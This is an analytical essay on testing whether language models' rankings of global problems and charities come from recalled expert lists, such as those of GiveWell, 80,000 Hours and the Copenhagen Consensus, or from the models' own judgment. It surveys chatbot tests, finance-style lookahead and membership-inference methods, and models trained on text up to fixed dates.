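| GPT 5.5 (extended) | 2 | 2 | – | – | 1 | – |
| GPT 5.5 (thinking) | 2 | 2 | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| Opus 4.6 (extended) | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | – |
| Grok 4.1 (fast) | 1 | 4 | 3 | – | 4 | – |
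| Sonnet 4.6 (adaptive) | 1 | 4 | 3 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 (thinking) | 0 | 4 | 4 | – | 1 | – |
| Gemini 3 (fast) | 0 | 4 | 3 | – | 1 | – |
| GPT 5.4 (thinking) | 0 | 3 | – | – | 2 | – |

Seven of the ten answers drew on effective altruist ideas or organisations. Five adopted the movement's principles, and two cited something associated with it. The other three still put global health first or second. Trammell says that two of those three also ranked AI risk highly, but it came third of four causes in one and last of four in the other.

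The answers about jobs scored higher. Their table has an extra column for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary.

| Model | Score | Causes listed | AI risk | Other catastrophic risks | Global health | Animal welfare | Earning to give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 (thinking) | 3 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 4 |
| Gemini 3 (fast) | 3 | 7 | 6 | 7 | – | – | 4 |
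| Gemini 3 (pro) | 2 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | – | – | 4 |
| GPT 5.4 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 1 | 2 | – | – | 4 |
| GPT 5.5 (extended) | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 (adaptive) | 2 | 6 | – | – | 1 | – | – |
| Opus 4.7 (adaptive) | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3–4 | – | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 (fast) | 1 | 8 | – | – | 7 | – | – |
| GPT 5.5 (thinking) | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Opus 4.6 (extended) | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | – | – | 4 |

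Every answer about jobs drew on effective altruism to some degree. Seven ranked work on AI risk first, second or tied for second, and seven mentioned earning to give, always in fourth or fifth place. Few people outside the movement use the term "earning to give", so its use in seven answers is good evidence that the movement's writing influenced them.

In the two tables, GPT 5.5 with extended reasoning put global health first for money and didn't mention AI risk, but for jobs it put AI risk first and global health third. The two problems are the same size whichever question the model answers, but a different organisation has written most about each question. GiveWell advises donors and concentrates on global health, while 80,000 Hours advises people on careers and concentrates on AI. Models that repeated each organisation's advice on its own subject would produce this pattern. The rankings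 could also differ because an extra worker and an extra dollar do the most good in different places.

Trammell's figures can't replace a rank correlation with an expert list, because he recorded a few broad categories and most answers left some of them out. Only GPT 5.5 with extended reasoning ranked all four causes, and only on jobs. If pandemics stand in for other catastrophic risks, its order differs from that of 80,000 Hours only in placing global health above animals, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.8. But a random ordering of four items would have a correlation at least that high one time in six.

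### How robust is the result?

Two days after publishing the test, Trammell added a warning that the results depended more on the prompt than he had thought. He had asked his mother, who gives mainly to local and Catholic charities, to put the question about money in her own words to the free versions of three chatbots. She asked what each would do with the money rather than where it would give it. Claude's answer scored 2, ChatGPT's 1 and Gemini's 0. Trammell found these answers clearly further from effective altruism than his own results. He attributed most of the difference to the free version of ChatGPT and some of it to the wording.

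All three of those scores are within the range the same companies' models reached in the main test, where Gemini 3 scored 0, 0 and 3 on money in its three settings. Each table records a single answer per configuration, and a commenter who repeated the questions found the answers varied a good deal between attempts, so differences of a point or two between models mean little. Trammell also scored the answers himself and acknowledges that grouping the causes sometimes required arbitrary judgment calls.

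The models might also have adapted their answers to the person asking. Trammell used private chat modes, but a commenter noted that Claude still receives a user's custom instructions there, and Trammell thought his location in the San Francisco Bay Area might have mattered. The commenter then put the question about money to all the models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models without a user's chat settings, and saw the same behaviour. Personal settings are therefore unlikely to explain the main result.

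Other readers changed the language or the setting. One prompted ChatGPT and Gemini in French and Spanish and saw little difference from English. Another asked how to think about charitable obligations in Jewish, Muslim and Christian terms. About one paragraph in six of the answers resembled effective altruism, and ChatGPT suggested putting 10 to 20 percent of the donations towards high-impact global giving. But when a reader told Gemini about taking a son to hospital and wanting to do more for less fortunate parents, its answers contained nothing like effective altruism.

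Chinese models showed the same leaning. DeepSeek recommended funds run by GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators and EA Funds, and Qwen and Kimi gave similar, perhaps slightly milder, answers. But the commenter who tested them prompted them in English, and another reader asked whether Chinese prompts would give the same result.

### Where does the leaning come from?

Trammell doubts that effective altruists at AI companies put this tendency into the models deliberately, because Claude showed it no more strongly than ChatGPT or Gemini. His scores support this view. Averaged over both questions, the Claude and Gemini configurations each score 1.8, the GPT configurations 1.5 and Grok 1. The results from Chinese models are also better explained by widely shared text than by one company's staff, although Chinese developers could have trained their models partly on the output of American ones.

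One commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the models might just be giving the most common answer to an unusual question. People rarely ask where to give money, or which job is most moral, without a particular cause or situation in mind. Perhaps most of the good writing that does address these questions in general terms comes from effective altruists or people close to them.

Trammell replied that his question about money didn't call for an impartial answer. A model could have answered that it would give to something related to AI because it is an AI, or to a cause that its company cares about. He found it interesting that models answer fairly impartially when nothing in the prompt pushes them to.

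His reply shows that the impartial view needs explaining, but it doesn't rule out the commenter's explanation, because a model could have learned to be impartial from the same body of writing. If the commenter is right, the models' answers reflect how much a small literature discusses each cause, rather than any particular list.

An earlier test gives the commenter some support. *Answer engine optimisation* (2026) describes a one-hour exercise on 31 January. Two people asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok six ordinary donor questions and scored the answers from 1 to 5 for agreement with evidence-based charity recommendations. Answers about the best charities in the world averaged 4.3, those about the best non-profits in Africa 2.2, and those about how to help animals 1.3. The models mostly listed the largest organisations for Africa, and their answers about animals covered responsible pet ownership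 and wildlife but hardly mentioned farms.

When the testers asked why farms had received so little attention, all three models gave data on the scale of the problem and cited sources close to effective altruism. The models therefore had the facts about farmed animals, but their first answers left out the scale and followed what people usually write in reply to such a question. Those answers weren't necessarily bad, since a person who asks how to help animals may want advice about pets.

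Trammell also described a case in which a model seemed to rely on one document. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 how the suffering of a split-brain patient, whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, compares with that of other people. He thought the model was "anchoring on the logic of this EA Forum post", which discussed the same question. This is only his impression, and the model might have found the post by searching the web.

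The names and jargon in the May answers leave little doubt that effective altruist writing influences what models recommend. But we can't tell from them whether the models also weigh the evidence themselves. A model that compared death tolls and costs for itself and then mentioned GiveWell in support would score 1, and so would a model that had simply absorbed GiveWell's conclusions. The answers that scored 0 aren't independent confirmation either, because a model can repeat a conclusion without naming its source. Trammell's scoring didn't cover the Copenhagen Consensus, so the test provides no evidence about its influence.

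Nobody appears to have published a larger replication of the May test. *Value Leakage* (2026) is more systematic, but it tests whether a model's answer becomes biased when a donation depends on it. It used five pairs of charities and found bias only in Claude models and only for two pairs. Claude favoured Doctors Without Borders over Greenpeace and UNICEF over the Red Cross. Those preferences could come from almost any writing about charity.

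Future tests may be harder to interpret, because some charities' supporters now want to influence models' answers. *Answer engine optimisation* describes an exercise intended to help effective giving organisations appear more often in those answers. A commenter on the post suggested that charities write question-and-answer pages in the words a user would type. If those pages enter the training data, models' answers will match the charities' recommendations more often, whether or not the models have become better at judging those recommendations.

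## Can recall be told apart from judgment when the ranking is public?

Several tests need only a published list and access to the model. The tester can ask the model what it recalls, statistically remove the effect of that recall, or change the facts and see whether the ranking changes with them. Most of the evidence on how well these tests work comes from finance, where researchers want to know whether a model is forecasting prices or recalling them.

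### Asking for the list

The simplest test is a recall probe. The tester asks the model to rank the 30 proposals of the 2012 Copenhagen panel by how much good a dollar would do. In a fresh conversation, with web search turned off, the tester asks for the panel's ranking, without reasons, and tells the model to answer "unknown" wherever it doesn't remember. The tester can then compare the model's own ranking, its recollection of the panel's ranking, and the published list.

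If the model recites the panel's ranking accurately, a close match with its own ranking proves little, because a model with good judgment might also agree with the panel. Mistakes in the recital are more informative. Suppose the model recites tobacco taxes as fifth, when the panel placed them 22nd, and its own ranking also puts them fifth. This suggests that the model copied its ranking from a faulty memory, but it may instead have based the recital on its own judgment. Tobacco taxes had the best ratio of benefits to costs among the chronic disease proposals, so a model that could not recall their place might guess a high one. The tester can check how readily the model guesses by asking for the ranking of a panel that never met. If the model produces a confident list, its recitals of real rankings may also be its own opinions.

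Another way to check for recall is to use gaps in the published copies of a ranking. The encyclopedia article on the Copenhagen Consensus lists only the 16 investments that the 2012 panel funded, out of the 30 it ranked. A model that learned the ranking from that article should agree with the panel much more closely on those 16 than on the other 14, whereas a model that relies on its own assessment should agree about equally on both. With so few items in each group, only a large difference would be good evidence of recall.

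A model that can't recite the list may still have learned from it. Developers often train models not to reproduce texts at length, and a model can learn the panel's conclusions from paraphrases without connecting them to the panel.

A recall probe would help explain a result on a topic close to cause prioritisation. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Their answers averaged 10.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Answers from the 1,321 AI researchers who had responded to the same question in a survey varied far more, with the middle 90 percent running from 0 to 70 percent.

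About 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers likely echo the training data, including published polls. More reasoning barely changed the estimates, which is also consistent with recall, although a well-founded opinion might be just as stable. The models weren't simply repeating the survey's headline numbers, which were a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among researchers. Kauk didn't ask the models which figures they recalled. If the models that recalled higher figures also gave higher estimates, that would be stronger evidence of recall.

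Asking chatbots to recite GiveWell's recommendations could also test a claim in *Answer engine optimisation*, which attributes chatbots' good answers about the best charities to GiveWell's consistent presence in training data and citations. The Against Malaria Foundation appeared reliably in those answers, while Malaria Consortium, Helen Keller International, New Incentives and GiveDirectly appeared inconsistently. If the recited lists showed the same pattern, the explanation would be more convincing.

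### Lookahead propensity

In *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) turned the recall probe into a measure of lookahead bias. A forecasting method has this bias if, when tested on past events, it uses information about what happened afterwards. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, 91,357 headlines about American companies from 2012 to 2023 and asked whether each was good, bad or neutral for the company's share price.

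One headline, from 28 July 2020, reported that Kodak's shares had tripled after a government loan to make drug ingredients. They rose again the next day, and a model whose training data covered that day's news might remember this instead of working out what the loan was worth. So in a separate query, with no headline, the researchers asked whether Kodak's closing price went up or down on 29 July. The model had to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, which gave the researchers their measure:

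lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1 means the model gives an answer, right or wrong, and a value near 0 means it answers "unknown". The model put nearly all the probability on "unknown" on about 42 percent of the company-days, and the propensity was 0.95 or higher on 23 percent. The first version of the paper instead used the probability the model assigned to the most surprising words in the prompt, which a later revision replaced with the recall question.

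The researchers then estimated a regression of this form:

next-day return = φ*F* + δ(*F* × *L*) + η*L* + company effects + date effects

*F* is the model's forecast, coded as 1 for good, 0 for neutral and -1 for bad, and *L* is the lookahead propensity. If the forecasts predict returns better on days that the model recalls, δ is positive. Gao and colleagues estimated φ at 0.141 and δ at 0.162 percentage points. A forecast one step more favourable therefore went with a return 0.141 points higher when *L* was 0 (no recall) and 0.303 points higher when *L* was 1 (certain recall). The estimate of δ was 3.64 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In a second application, the model forecast companies' capital spending from transcripts of their earnings calls. δ was again positive, but only about twice its standard error.

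For 2024, after the model's training cutoff, the propensity fell almost to zero and the researchers could no longer detect a positive δ, although this sample was a twelfth as large. The forecasts still predicted returns. The model therefore seems to have had some real skill at reading headlines, which memory made look greater.

The argument behind the test starts from a simple model of a contaminated forecast:

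forecast = μ + γ*L*ε

Here μ is the part of the outcome that a reader could work out from the news, ε is the part that nobody could have foreseen, and γ is how much the model's memory affects the forecast. If γ is 0, the forecast is equally accurate whatever the model remembers, and δ is 0. If γ is 0.5, the expected squared error on a fully remembered day is a quarter of that on a day the model doesn't remember at all, because the error is proportional to (1 − γ*L*)².

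The proof assumes that what the model has memorised is unrelated to how predictable the outcome was. That assumption is doubtful for shares, since the average propensity peaked at about 0.88 in 2020, when prices were also unusually volatile. It is even more doubtful for global problems. A model has probably memorised where experts ranked malaria, but its training data also contains a great deal of evidence about malaria. It could therefore match the experts more closely on malaria than on an obscure problem without copying their ranking.

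The recall question can also pick up guesses. P(up) minus P(down) on that question still predicted companies' capital spending after the cutoff, when outcomes could not have been recalled (the estimate was 2.98 times its standard error). The probabilities themselves were only around one in ten million. The result may reflect information about which companies tend to invest heavily, which could help here because the regression compared companies within an industry rather than each company with itself.

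A tester could adapt the method to the 2012 ranking by splitting the 30 proposals into all 435 possible pairs. For each pair, the tester asks the model which proposal the panel ranked higher, with "unknown" as an option, and in a separate conversation asks which would do more good per dollar. Suppose the model's second answer matched the panel's order on 85 percent of the pairs where it gave a ranking and 60 percent of those where it answered "unknown". Memory of the list would then plausibly explain much of the agreement, though 60 percent is still better than chance. Before drawing much from the difference, the tester should compare pairs that are equally far apart in the ranking, because the order of the 1st and 30th proposals is easier both to remember and to judge than that of the 14th and 15th. The pairs also overlap, since they all come from the same 30 proposals, so they provide much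 less information than 435 independent questions would.

### Was the text in the training data?

Membership inference tries to establish from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. One method, the surprising-words measure in the first version of Gao and colleagues' paper, takes the probability that the model assigns to each word given the words before it, and averages the logarithms of the lowest fifth. This average should be higher for a text the model has seen, because the text should contain fewer words that the model finds improbable.

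Researchers report the accuracy of such methods as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text from the training data gets a higher score than one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Gao and colleagues cite an average of 0.72 for the surprising-words method on a standard test and 0.88 on copyrighted books.

Later evidence casts doubt on such figures. In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) calculated five membership scores for seven models with different training cutoffs, using prompts about 50 large American companies. For each prompt, which concerned one company on one date, they tested whether the scores could identify the models whose training data covered that date. The raw scores seemed to do this extremely well, with AUCs as high as 0.99. But some models assign higher probability to almost any text than others do, and the GPT-2 models,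 which had the earliest cutoff, also assigned lower probability to most text. When the researchers put each model's scores on a common scale, the AUCs fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, no better than guessing.

One small model, TinyLlama, still seemed an exception, with an AUC of 0.93. Roy and colleagues then looked only at prompts dated within three months of its cutoff, where texts on either side differ in little except whether the model could have seen them. The AUC fell to 0.38, so the earlier score had apparently reflected gradual changes over the years. They also withdrew the trading results in the first version of their paper, partly because they had charged transaction costs to the competing strategies but not to their own.

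They tested only models with up to 7 billion parameters, and larger models memorise more. But they also cite earlier studies in which membership inference did little better than chance on language models' training data, and others in which a method that didn't use the model beat the leading techniques. In the cited work, detecting whole datasets looks more promising than detecting single passages.

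Even a perfect detector of whether a model saw a published cause ranking in training would add little, because the model probably did see it, and that doesn't show that its judgment depends on the ranking. A low score would be weak evidence that the model had never seen the ranking, since it might know the order from paraphrases.

A tester could instead write out the ranking and a thousand shuffled versions in the same words, then compare the probabilities that the model assigns to them. This avoids comparing texts that differ in style or date. If the published order received a higher probability than nearly all the others, the model would have some information about the order. It might have memorised the ranking, or it might rate a list that begins with child nutrition as more plausible than one that begins with cooling the planet.

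### Subtracting recall

If the tester has the model's recital as a complete ranking, a partial correlation can estimate how closely the model and the experts agree once both have been adjusted for it. Call the model's ranking M, the experts' E and the recital R. Then

partial correlation = (*r*ME − *r*MR × *r*ER) / √((1 − *r*MR²)(1 − *r*ER²))

where *r*ME is the correlation between the model and the experts, and so on. Suppose the model and the experts correlate at 0.80, and each correlates with the recital at 0.85. The numerator is 0.80 − 0.7225 = 0.0775 and the denominator is 1 − 0.7225 = 0.2775, so the partial correlation is about 0.28. Most of the impressive 0.80 has gone.

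The result is sensitive to small errors. If both correlations with the recital were 0.80 instead of 0.85, the partial correlation would be 0.44, and if both were 0.90, it would be slightly negative. With 30 proposals, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.28 runs from about -0.10 to 0.59, so the tester couldn't rule out a partial correlation of zero. The tester would need about 50 proposals to distinguish 0.28 clearly from zero.

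Even an exact figure would be hard to interpret, as two hypothetical models show. The first can recite the panel's list almost perfectly but ignores it and ranks problems by its own assessment. Its ranking and the experts' each correlate at 0.9 with the true ranking, and their errors are unrelated. The second has no assessment of its own and works from an imperfect memory of the list. That memory correlates at 0.9 with the list, and the model's ranking and its recited version of the list each correlate at 0.9 with the memory.

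| Correlation | Model that judges for itself | Model that copies |
|---|---|---|
| Model's ranking and experts | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Model's ranking and recital | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Recital and experts | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Model's ranking and experts, controlling for recital | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The copier scores slightly higher than the independent model. Its recital is a noisy measure of what it remembers, so controlling for the recital leaves some of the copying in its score. The independent model loses half its score because its recital is nearly the same as the experts' ranking, which contains much of the truth, so controlling for the recital removes agreement that comes from the facts. If the recital were perfect, it would be identical to the experts' ranking, and the formula would divide zero by zero.

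The tester can control for discussion volume in the same way, using the number of documents about each problem in a public collection of training text. This might even raise the model's score against the 80,000 Hours list, which favours neglected problems. Suppose a model correlates at 0.50 with the list and 0.30 with discussion volume, while the list correlates at -0.30 with discussion volume. The partial correlation is then 0.65, which suggests that the model's tendency to rank much-discussed problems higher was hiding some of its agreement with the list.

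But people write about malaria partly because it kills so many people. A model that ranked malaria high because of the deaths would lose credit after the adjustment. Discussion volume and recall are also hard to separate, since models tend to recall what appears often in their training data.

### Four checks on a currency forecaster

Izadyar (2026) combined several of these tests in a study of exchange rates, *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*. The study used GPT-4o to classify about 175,000 undated economic announcements from 1996 to 2024, such as inflation and employment figures, by whether each should strengthen or weaken the currency concerned. A trading strategy that bought the currencies with the best news and sold those with the worst had a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its variability) above 0.7. Izadyar ran four tests of whether GPT-4o was reasoning from the figures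 or recalling what had happened to the currencies.

In one check, he asked the model to guess the year of each announcement. Averaged over the years, it was right about 5.7 percent of the time, compared with about 3.4 percent for random guessing among 29 years. The model could therefore rarely date an announcement, and without the date it would have difficulty recalling what the currency did next. A tester who disguises a problem can run the same kind of check by asking the model to name the problem.

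Izadyar also compared GPT-4o with GPT-3.5, whose training data end two years earlier. If memory affected the two models' scores, they should have diverged in the period covered only by GPT-4o's training data. But the scores for each currency remained highly correlated, and a regression showed no significant change in the difference between them. The regression compared average scores, though, and memory could make scores more accurate without raising them. Two years may also be too short to reveal a small effect, as Izadyar acknowledges.

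GPT-4o might instead have learned a general pattern, for example that a currency tends to rise after high inflation. Izadyar asked it 1,000 times per currency for the historical correlation between inflation and the next month's return, and did the same for unemployment. The answers varied widely and their averages missed the true values. GPT-4o therefore probably hadn't memorised the correlations precisely, but a model can use a pattern without being able to state it as a number. An equivalent test for cause prioritisation would ask a model which kinds of problem the experts favour, since it could follow their general preferences without remembering their list.

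The last test is the most persuasive. Izadyar asked GPT-4o directly whether each currency had strengthened or weakened in each month, then built an imaginary portfolio from the answers. This "pure hindsight portfolio" had a Sharpe ratio of 0.91, so the model remembered a good deal. The portfolio did best in the 2008 financial crisis and earned little before 2008 or after the model's cutoff. If the original strategy had relied on the same memories, its returns should have risen and fallen with those of the hindsight portfolio. Instead, the two were slightly negatively correlated, and the strategy remained profitable after its returns were adjusted for those of the hindsight portfolio.

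This last test works because currency returns are facts about the world, whether or not anyone records them. Izadyar could therefore test how well the model predicted them beyond what it remembered. When a model is tested against a published cause ranking, the list it remembers is also the answer key, so a model that remembers the list perfectly has nothing left to predict.

### Changing the facts

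A tester can separate recall from judgment by giving the model a briefing with altered figures for deaths, costs and existing spending. The model's ranking should change if it depends on those figures, and stay the same if it relies on the published list.

The tester needs to work out beforehand how far the ranking should move. In the fuel contaminant example, with 400,000 deaths and 20 million dollars of spending a year, each death averted costs 500 dollars. Three different changes to the briefing would each raise that cost to 5,000 dollars. A tester could try all three, along with a change that shouldn't matter. They could also ask separately about the problem's size and the value of extra money.

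| Change to the briefing | Place when ranked by size | Place when ranked by good done per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths fall from 400,000 to 40,000 | Lower | Lower |
| Spending rises from 20 million to 200 million dollars | Same | Lower |
| Doubling the effort prevents 1 percent of deaths, not 10 | Same | Lower |
| The chemical has a different name | Same | Same |

A model that tracks magnitude in the briefing should match the middle column, and a model that applies the experts' method should match the last. The three changes that lower the problem's priority should all lower it by the same amount. If the model moves the problem down two places whether deaths fall by a tenth or by nine tenths, it is reacting to the presence of a change rather than its size.

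Rankings are a coarse measure, so the tester might also look for the point at which the model changes its verdict. If the victims were all one-year-olds and spending stayed at 20 million, a model that applied GiveWell's bar of roughly 7,000 dollars per life should stop recommending the programme when annual deaths fall below about 29,000.

The test is harder to interpret with real problems. A model told that malaria now kills a tenth as many people as before might reasonably doubt the briefing and leave malaria's rank unchanged, which would look like recall of a published ranking. To avoid this, the tester can say that the case is hypothetical, or change something that could plausibly have happened last week, such as a large new donation. Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat any striking figure as a hint that the tester wants a new answer. Changing irrelevant details, such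 as the chemical's name or the year of its discovery, helps to detect this.

### Disguised and invented problems

To stop a model from recalling a problem's ranking, the tester can hide which problem it is. But "a parasitic disease spread by mosquitoes that mainly kills young children in Africa" is still obviously malaria. Shortening the description to "a disease that kills children" hides the problem but leaves out what a judge would need to know about treatment and prevention. Finance researchers who remove company names from their prompts face the same trade-off. Roy and colleagues cite a study of earnings-call transcripts in which the information lost through anonymising often did more harm than the bias it was meant to remove.

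A useful variation is to give the model the same briefing twice, once with the real name and once disguised. If it ranks the named version higher, something it associates with the name is affecting its judgment. This might be the published ranking or sound knowledge that the briefing leaves out, such as a long record of successful treatment.

Invented problems need no disguise if they are really new. *Story Imprinting* (2026) used 24 pairs of fictional charities to test for changes in models' attitudes to the future. One charity in each pair worked on large risks with uncertain or distant benefits, and the other on concrete, measurable outcomes in the present. The descriptions avoided the word "longtermism", a term for the view that the long-term future deserves special weight. The researchers showed each pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first option, and measured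 the probability that the model gave to each answer. One fictional charity, the "Pathogen Surveillance Foundation", looks for new pathogens before they cause outbreaks. The charity is on no list, but the 80,000 Hours list includes pandemics, and a model could simply apply what it had learned about them.

The fuel contaminant goes further because the problem itself is new, so a model that places it correctly must be using the figures in the briefing. But this shows only that the model can reason from supplied figures, which for the contaminant requires little more than division. Most people who ask a chatbot about the world's problems don't supply death tolls. They rely on the model's existing sense of what matters, and a model could do the arithmetic perfectly and still repeat the 80,000 Hours list when it has no figures. It could also have a well-founded sense of how serious familiar problems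 are but make mistakes with a briefing.

A tester can use an invented problem to measure that stored sense indirectly. The briefing gives figures for the contaminant but none for malaria, and the model picks the larger problem. The tester then varies the contaminant's death toll until the model picks each about half the time. If this happens at 300,000 deaths, the model is treating malaria as roughly a 300,000-death problem, even if it gives a different figure when asked directly. Repeating this for ten familiar problems would give an implied size for each, which the tester could compare with mortality figures and the experts' ranking. The comparison would be fairest for problems that do most of their harm by killing people, because a model might rightly give extra weight to a disease that also disables many survivors.

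## What happens if the documents are taken out of the training data, or put in?

The tests described so far use finished models that were probably trained on the rankings. A more direct test is to change the training data. A researcher would train one set of models on ordinary data and another on the same data without the ranking documents, then have both sets rank the same problems. Each set needs several models because training starts from random numbers, so even models trained on identical data can produce different rankings. If the rankings differ more between the two sets than within each set, the documents influenced the rankings. Otherwise, models can reach the same ranking without those documents.

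Nobody appears to have run this experiment on cause rankings. But researchers have changed training data for other reasons, and their work gives some idea of what the experiment would cost and how its results could mislead.

### Models that stop at a date

The simplest way to leave documents out is to use only text from before a certain date. Finance researchers train models this way to test forecasts of past prices without hindsight. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler saved them and gave each model about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from before its cutoff. A page saved in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but the rule only has to exclude later text. Training each model took about 2,000 hours of computing on an A100, a processor widely used for AI.

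*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) uses larger models and more text. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) goes further back, with a chat model for every year from 1999. Two other groups used historical text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, and *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model whose training text stops at the end of 1930.

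| Built by | Parameters | Cutoffs | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | about 1.5 billion | yearly, 1999–2024 | 70 billion tokens |
| Yan and colleagues | 1.3 billion | yearly, 2013–2024 | 100 billion tokens each |
| Kelly and colleagues | 1.5 and 4 billion | yearly, 2013–2024 | 170 billion and 1 trillion tokens |
| Luo and colleagues | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 54 billion tokens |
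| Levine and colleagues | 13 billion | 1930 | 260 billion tokens |

Yan and colleagues also measured how much a forecaster gains from training on text written after the event. They had both the model from the year before each headline and the 2024 model label 61,290 company headlines as good, bad or neutral for the share price. When the forecast was one standard deviation more favourable, the next day's return was 0.28 percentage points higher with the earlier models and 0.33 points higher with the 2024 model. Most of the predictive power therefore remained without hindsight, although a further regression found a highly statistically significant contribution from hindsight.

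A tester could make a similar comparison with the 2004 Copenhagen ranking, using the models of He and colleagues. If models learn the ranking from documents, agreement with it should be low up to the 2003 model and rise afterwards. If they learn from evidence about the problems, agreement should begin before the ranking existed and grow gradually. Consecutive models probably differ little in ability, which helps the comparison. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) cites a study in which newer models did no better than the ones they replaced at predicting returns from news. But the economists' papers appeared at about the same time as their ranking, so a sudden rise could come from either the papers or the ranking.

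The main obstacle is that these models are weak. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, the 2013, 2017 and 2024 models of Yan and colleagues score between 23 and 24 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The best model of Kelly and colleagues averages 58.1 percent on seven tests of common sense and comprehension, against 69.2 for Gemma-3-4B, a Google model of similar size with no date limit. Kelly and colleagues attribute such gaps largely to scale, and *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) lists commercial models with date limits and more than 500 billion parameters. But a model that can't beat guessing on MMLU would probably rank 30 proposals almost at random, whatever documents it was trained on.

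The quality of the text is also a problem with historical models. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, with the same design and amount of computing. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* offers the twin for controlled comparisons. The twin does better on standard tests. Leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap, and the developers suspect that scanning errors and a different mix of subjects explain the rest. In their experiments, models trained on text from conventional scanning software reached only 30 percent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. If talkie and its twin ranked the world's problems differently, scanning errors could be part of the reason.

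Modern information can also get past a cutoff when a document has the wrong date or an old book has a new introduction. Information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations got into talkie, for example. Modern information can also come from the example conversations used to train a model to answer questions. He et al. used GPT-4.1 to discard conversations that referred to anything from after 1999. Luo et al. argue that removing such references isn't enough because modern habits of language remain, so they allowed only words from the historical source and a short list of function words in the example answers.

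This matters more for cause rankings than for share prices. An example answer about charity could teach a model trained only on text up to 2006 to compare lives saved per dollar, without mentioning anything later than 2006. Levine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers during training, and Claude models leaned towards effective altruism in the May 2026 test, so talkie's views on giving might partly come from Claude. A tester could avoid this by using the model before such training and comparing the probabilities it assigns to different endings of a sentence about where to donate.

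### A model from 2006

When Trammell reported the May 2026 test, he asked how models would answer his question about giving money away if developers had trained them on text from twenty years ago. That text would predate both GiveWell, which began in 2007, and 80,000 Hours, which began in 2011. In 2006 the best-known guides were services such as Charity Navigator, which rated charities largely by overhead, the share of their spending that goes on administration and fundraising.

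Each of the five explanations of agreement leads to a different expectation about the 2006 model:

| If models agree with experts through | The 2006 model should favour |
|---|---|
| Magnitude tracking | Problems with the largest known tolls at the time, such as HIV/AIDS and malaria, whatever the charities' overheads |
| Document reproduction | Charities with low overheads, or the first choices of the 2004 Copenhagen panel |
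| Following discussion volume | Famous charities and disasters then in the news, such as the 2004 tsunami and Hurricane Katrina |
| Applying the experts' method | Cheap ways to save lives that lacked funding, such as bed nets |
| Learning from the same evidence | Today's expert choices where good evidence existed by 2006, and other causes where it came later |

If a model trained only on text up to 2006 recommended fighting malaria, the recommendation couldn't have come from GiveWell. It could still have come from the 2004 Copenhagen panel, which ranked malaria control fourth, so a model whose training data ends in 2003 would be a better test. If the 2006 model recommended choosing charities by their overheads, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model lacks both GiveWell's conclusions and the trials and cost estimates published since 2006. A modern model might answer differently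 because of either one, and a date limit removes both, so the test can't show which is responsible. The world has also changed, so a recommendation that was right in 2006 could look wrong when compared with a list from 2026.

One of He and colleagues' models has a 2006 cutoff. To check for leaks, they had each model complete a list of American presidents, and no model correctly named the winner of an election after its cutoff. The 2006 model named George W. Bush as the winner in 2008, 2016, 2020 and 2024. But every model from 2015 onwards also named Bush for 2008, even though its training data included years of text about Obama's presidency. A model can therefore fail to mention something that appeared many times in its training data.

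These models are also poor at answering questions. An automatic judge preferred the 2005 model's answers to those of Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model trained on about 31 times as much text, only 13 percent of the time. A strong modern model could be asked to answer as if it were 2006 instead, but it would have to suppress information from later years. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which discusses models of pre-1918 Polish, points out that a model trained only on text from the period doesn't have this problem.

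### Removing only the lists

A filter can remove ranking documents and keep other text from the same years. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses filtering to build safeguards into models that anyone can download. Its materials include prompts for rewriting a scientific document as a lecture or a multiple-choice exam, which shows that the same content can appear in very different forms. A filter that looks for the Copenhagen list would miss a newspaper column that argues for child nutrition over green energy.

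The researcher could therefore use several filters, each removing more than the last. The narrowest would remove the lists and their near copies. If the model's ranking stayed the same, this would prove little, because paraphrases would remain. A wider filter would remove every passage that reports the experts' conclusions or argues from them, and leave the mortality statistics, trials and cost studies. An unchanged ranking would then be good evidence that the model can reach it without the experts' conclusions. The widest filter would also remove the experts' explanations of their methods, because the model might have learned to apply those methods.

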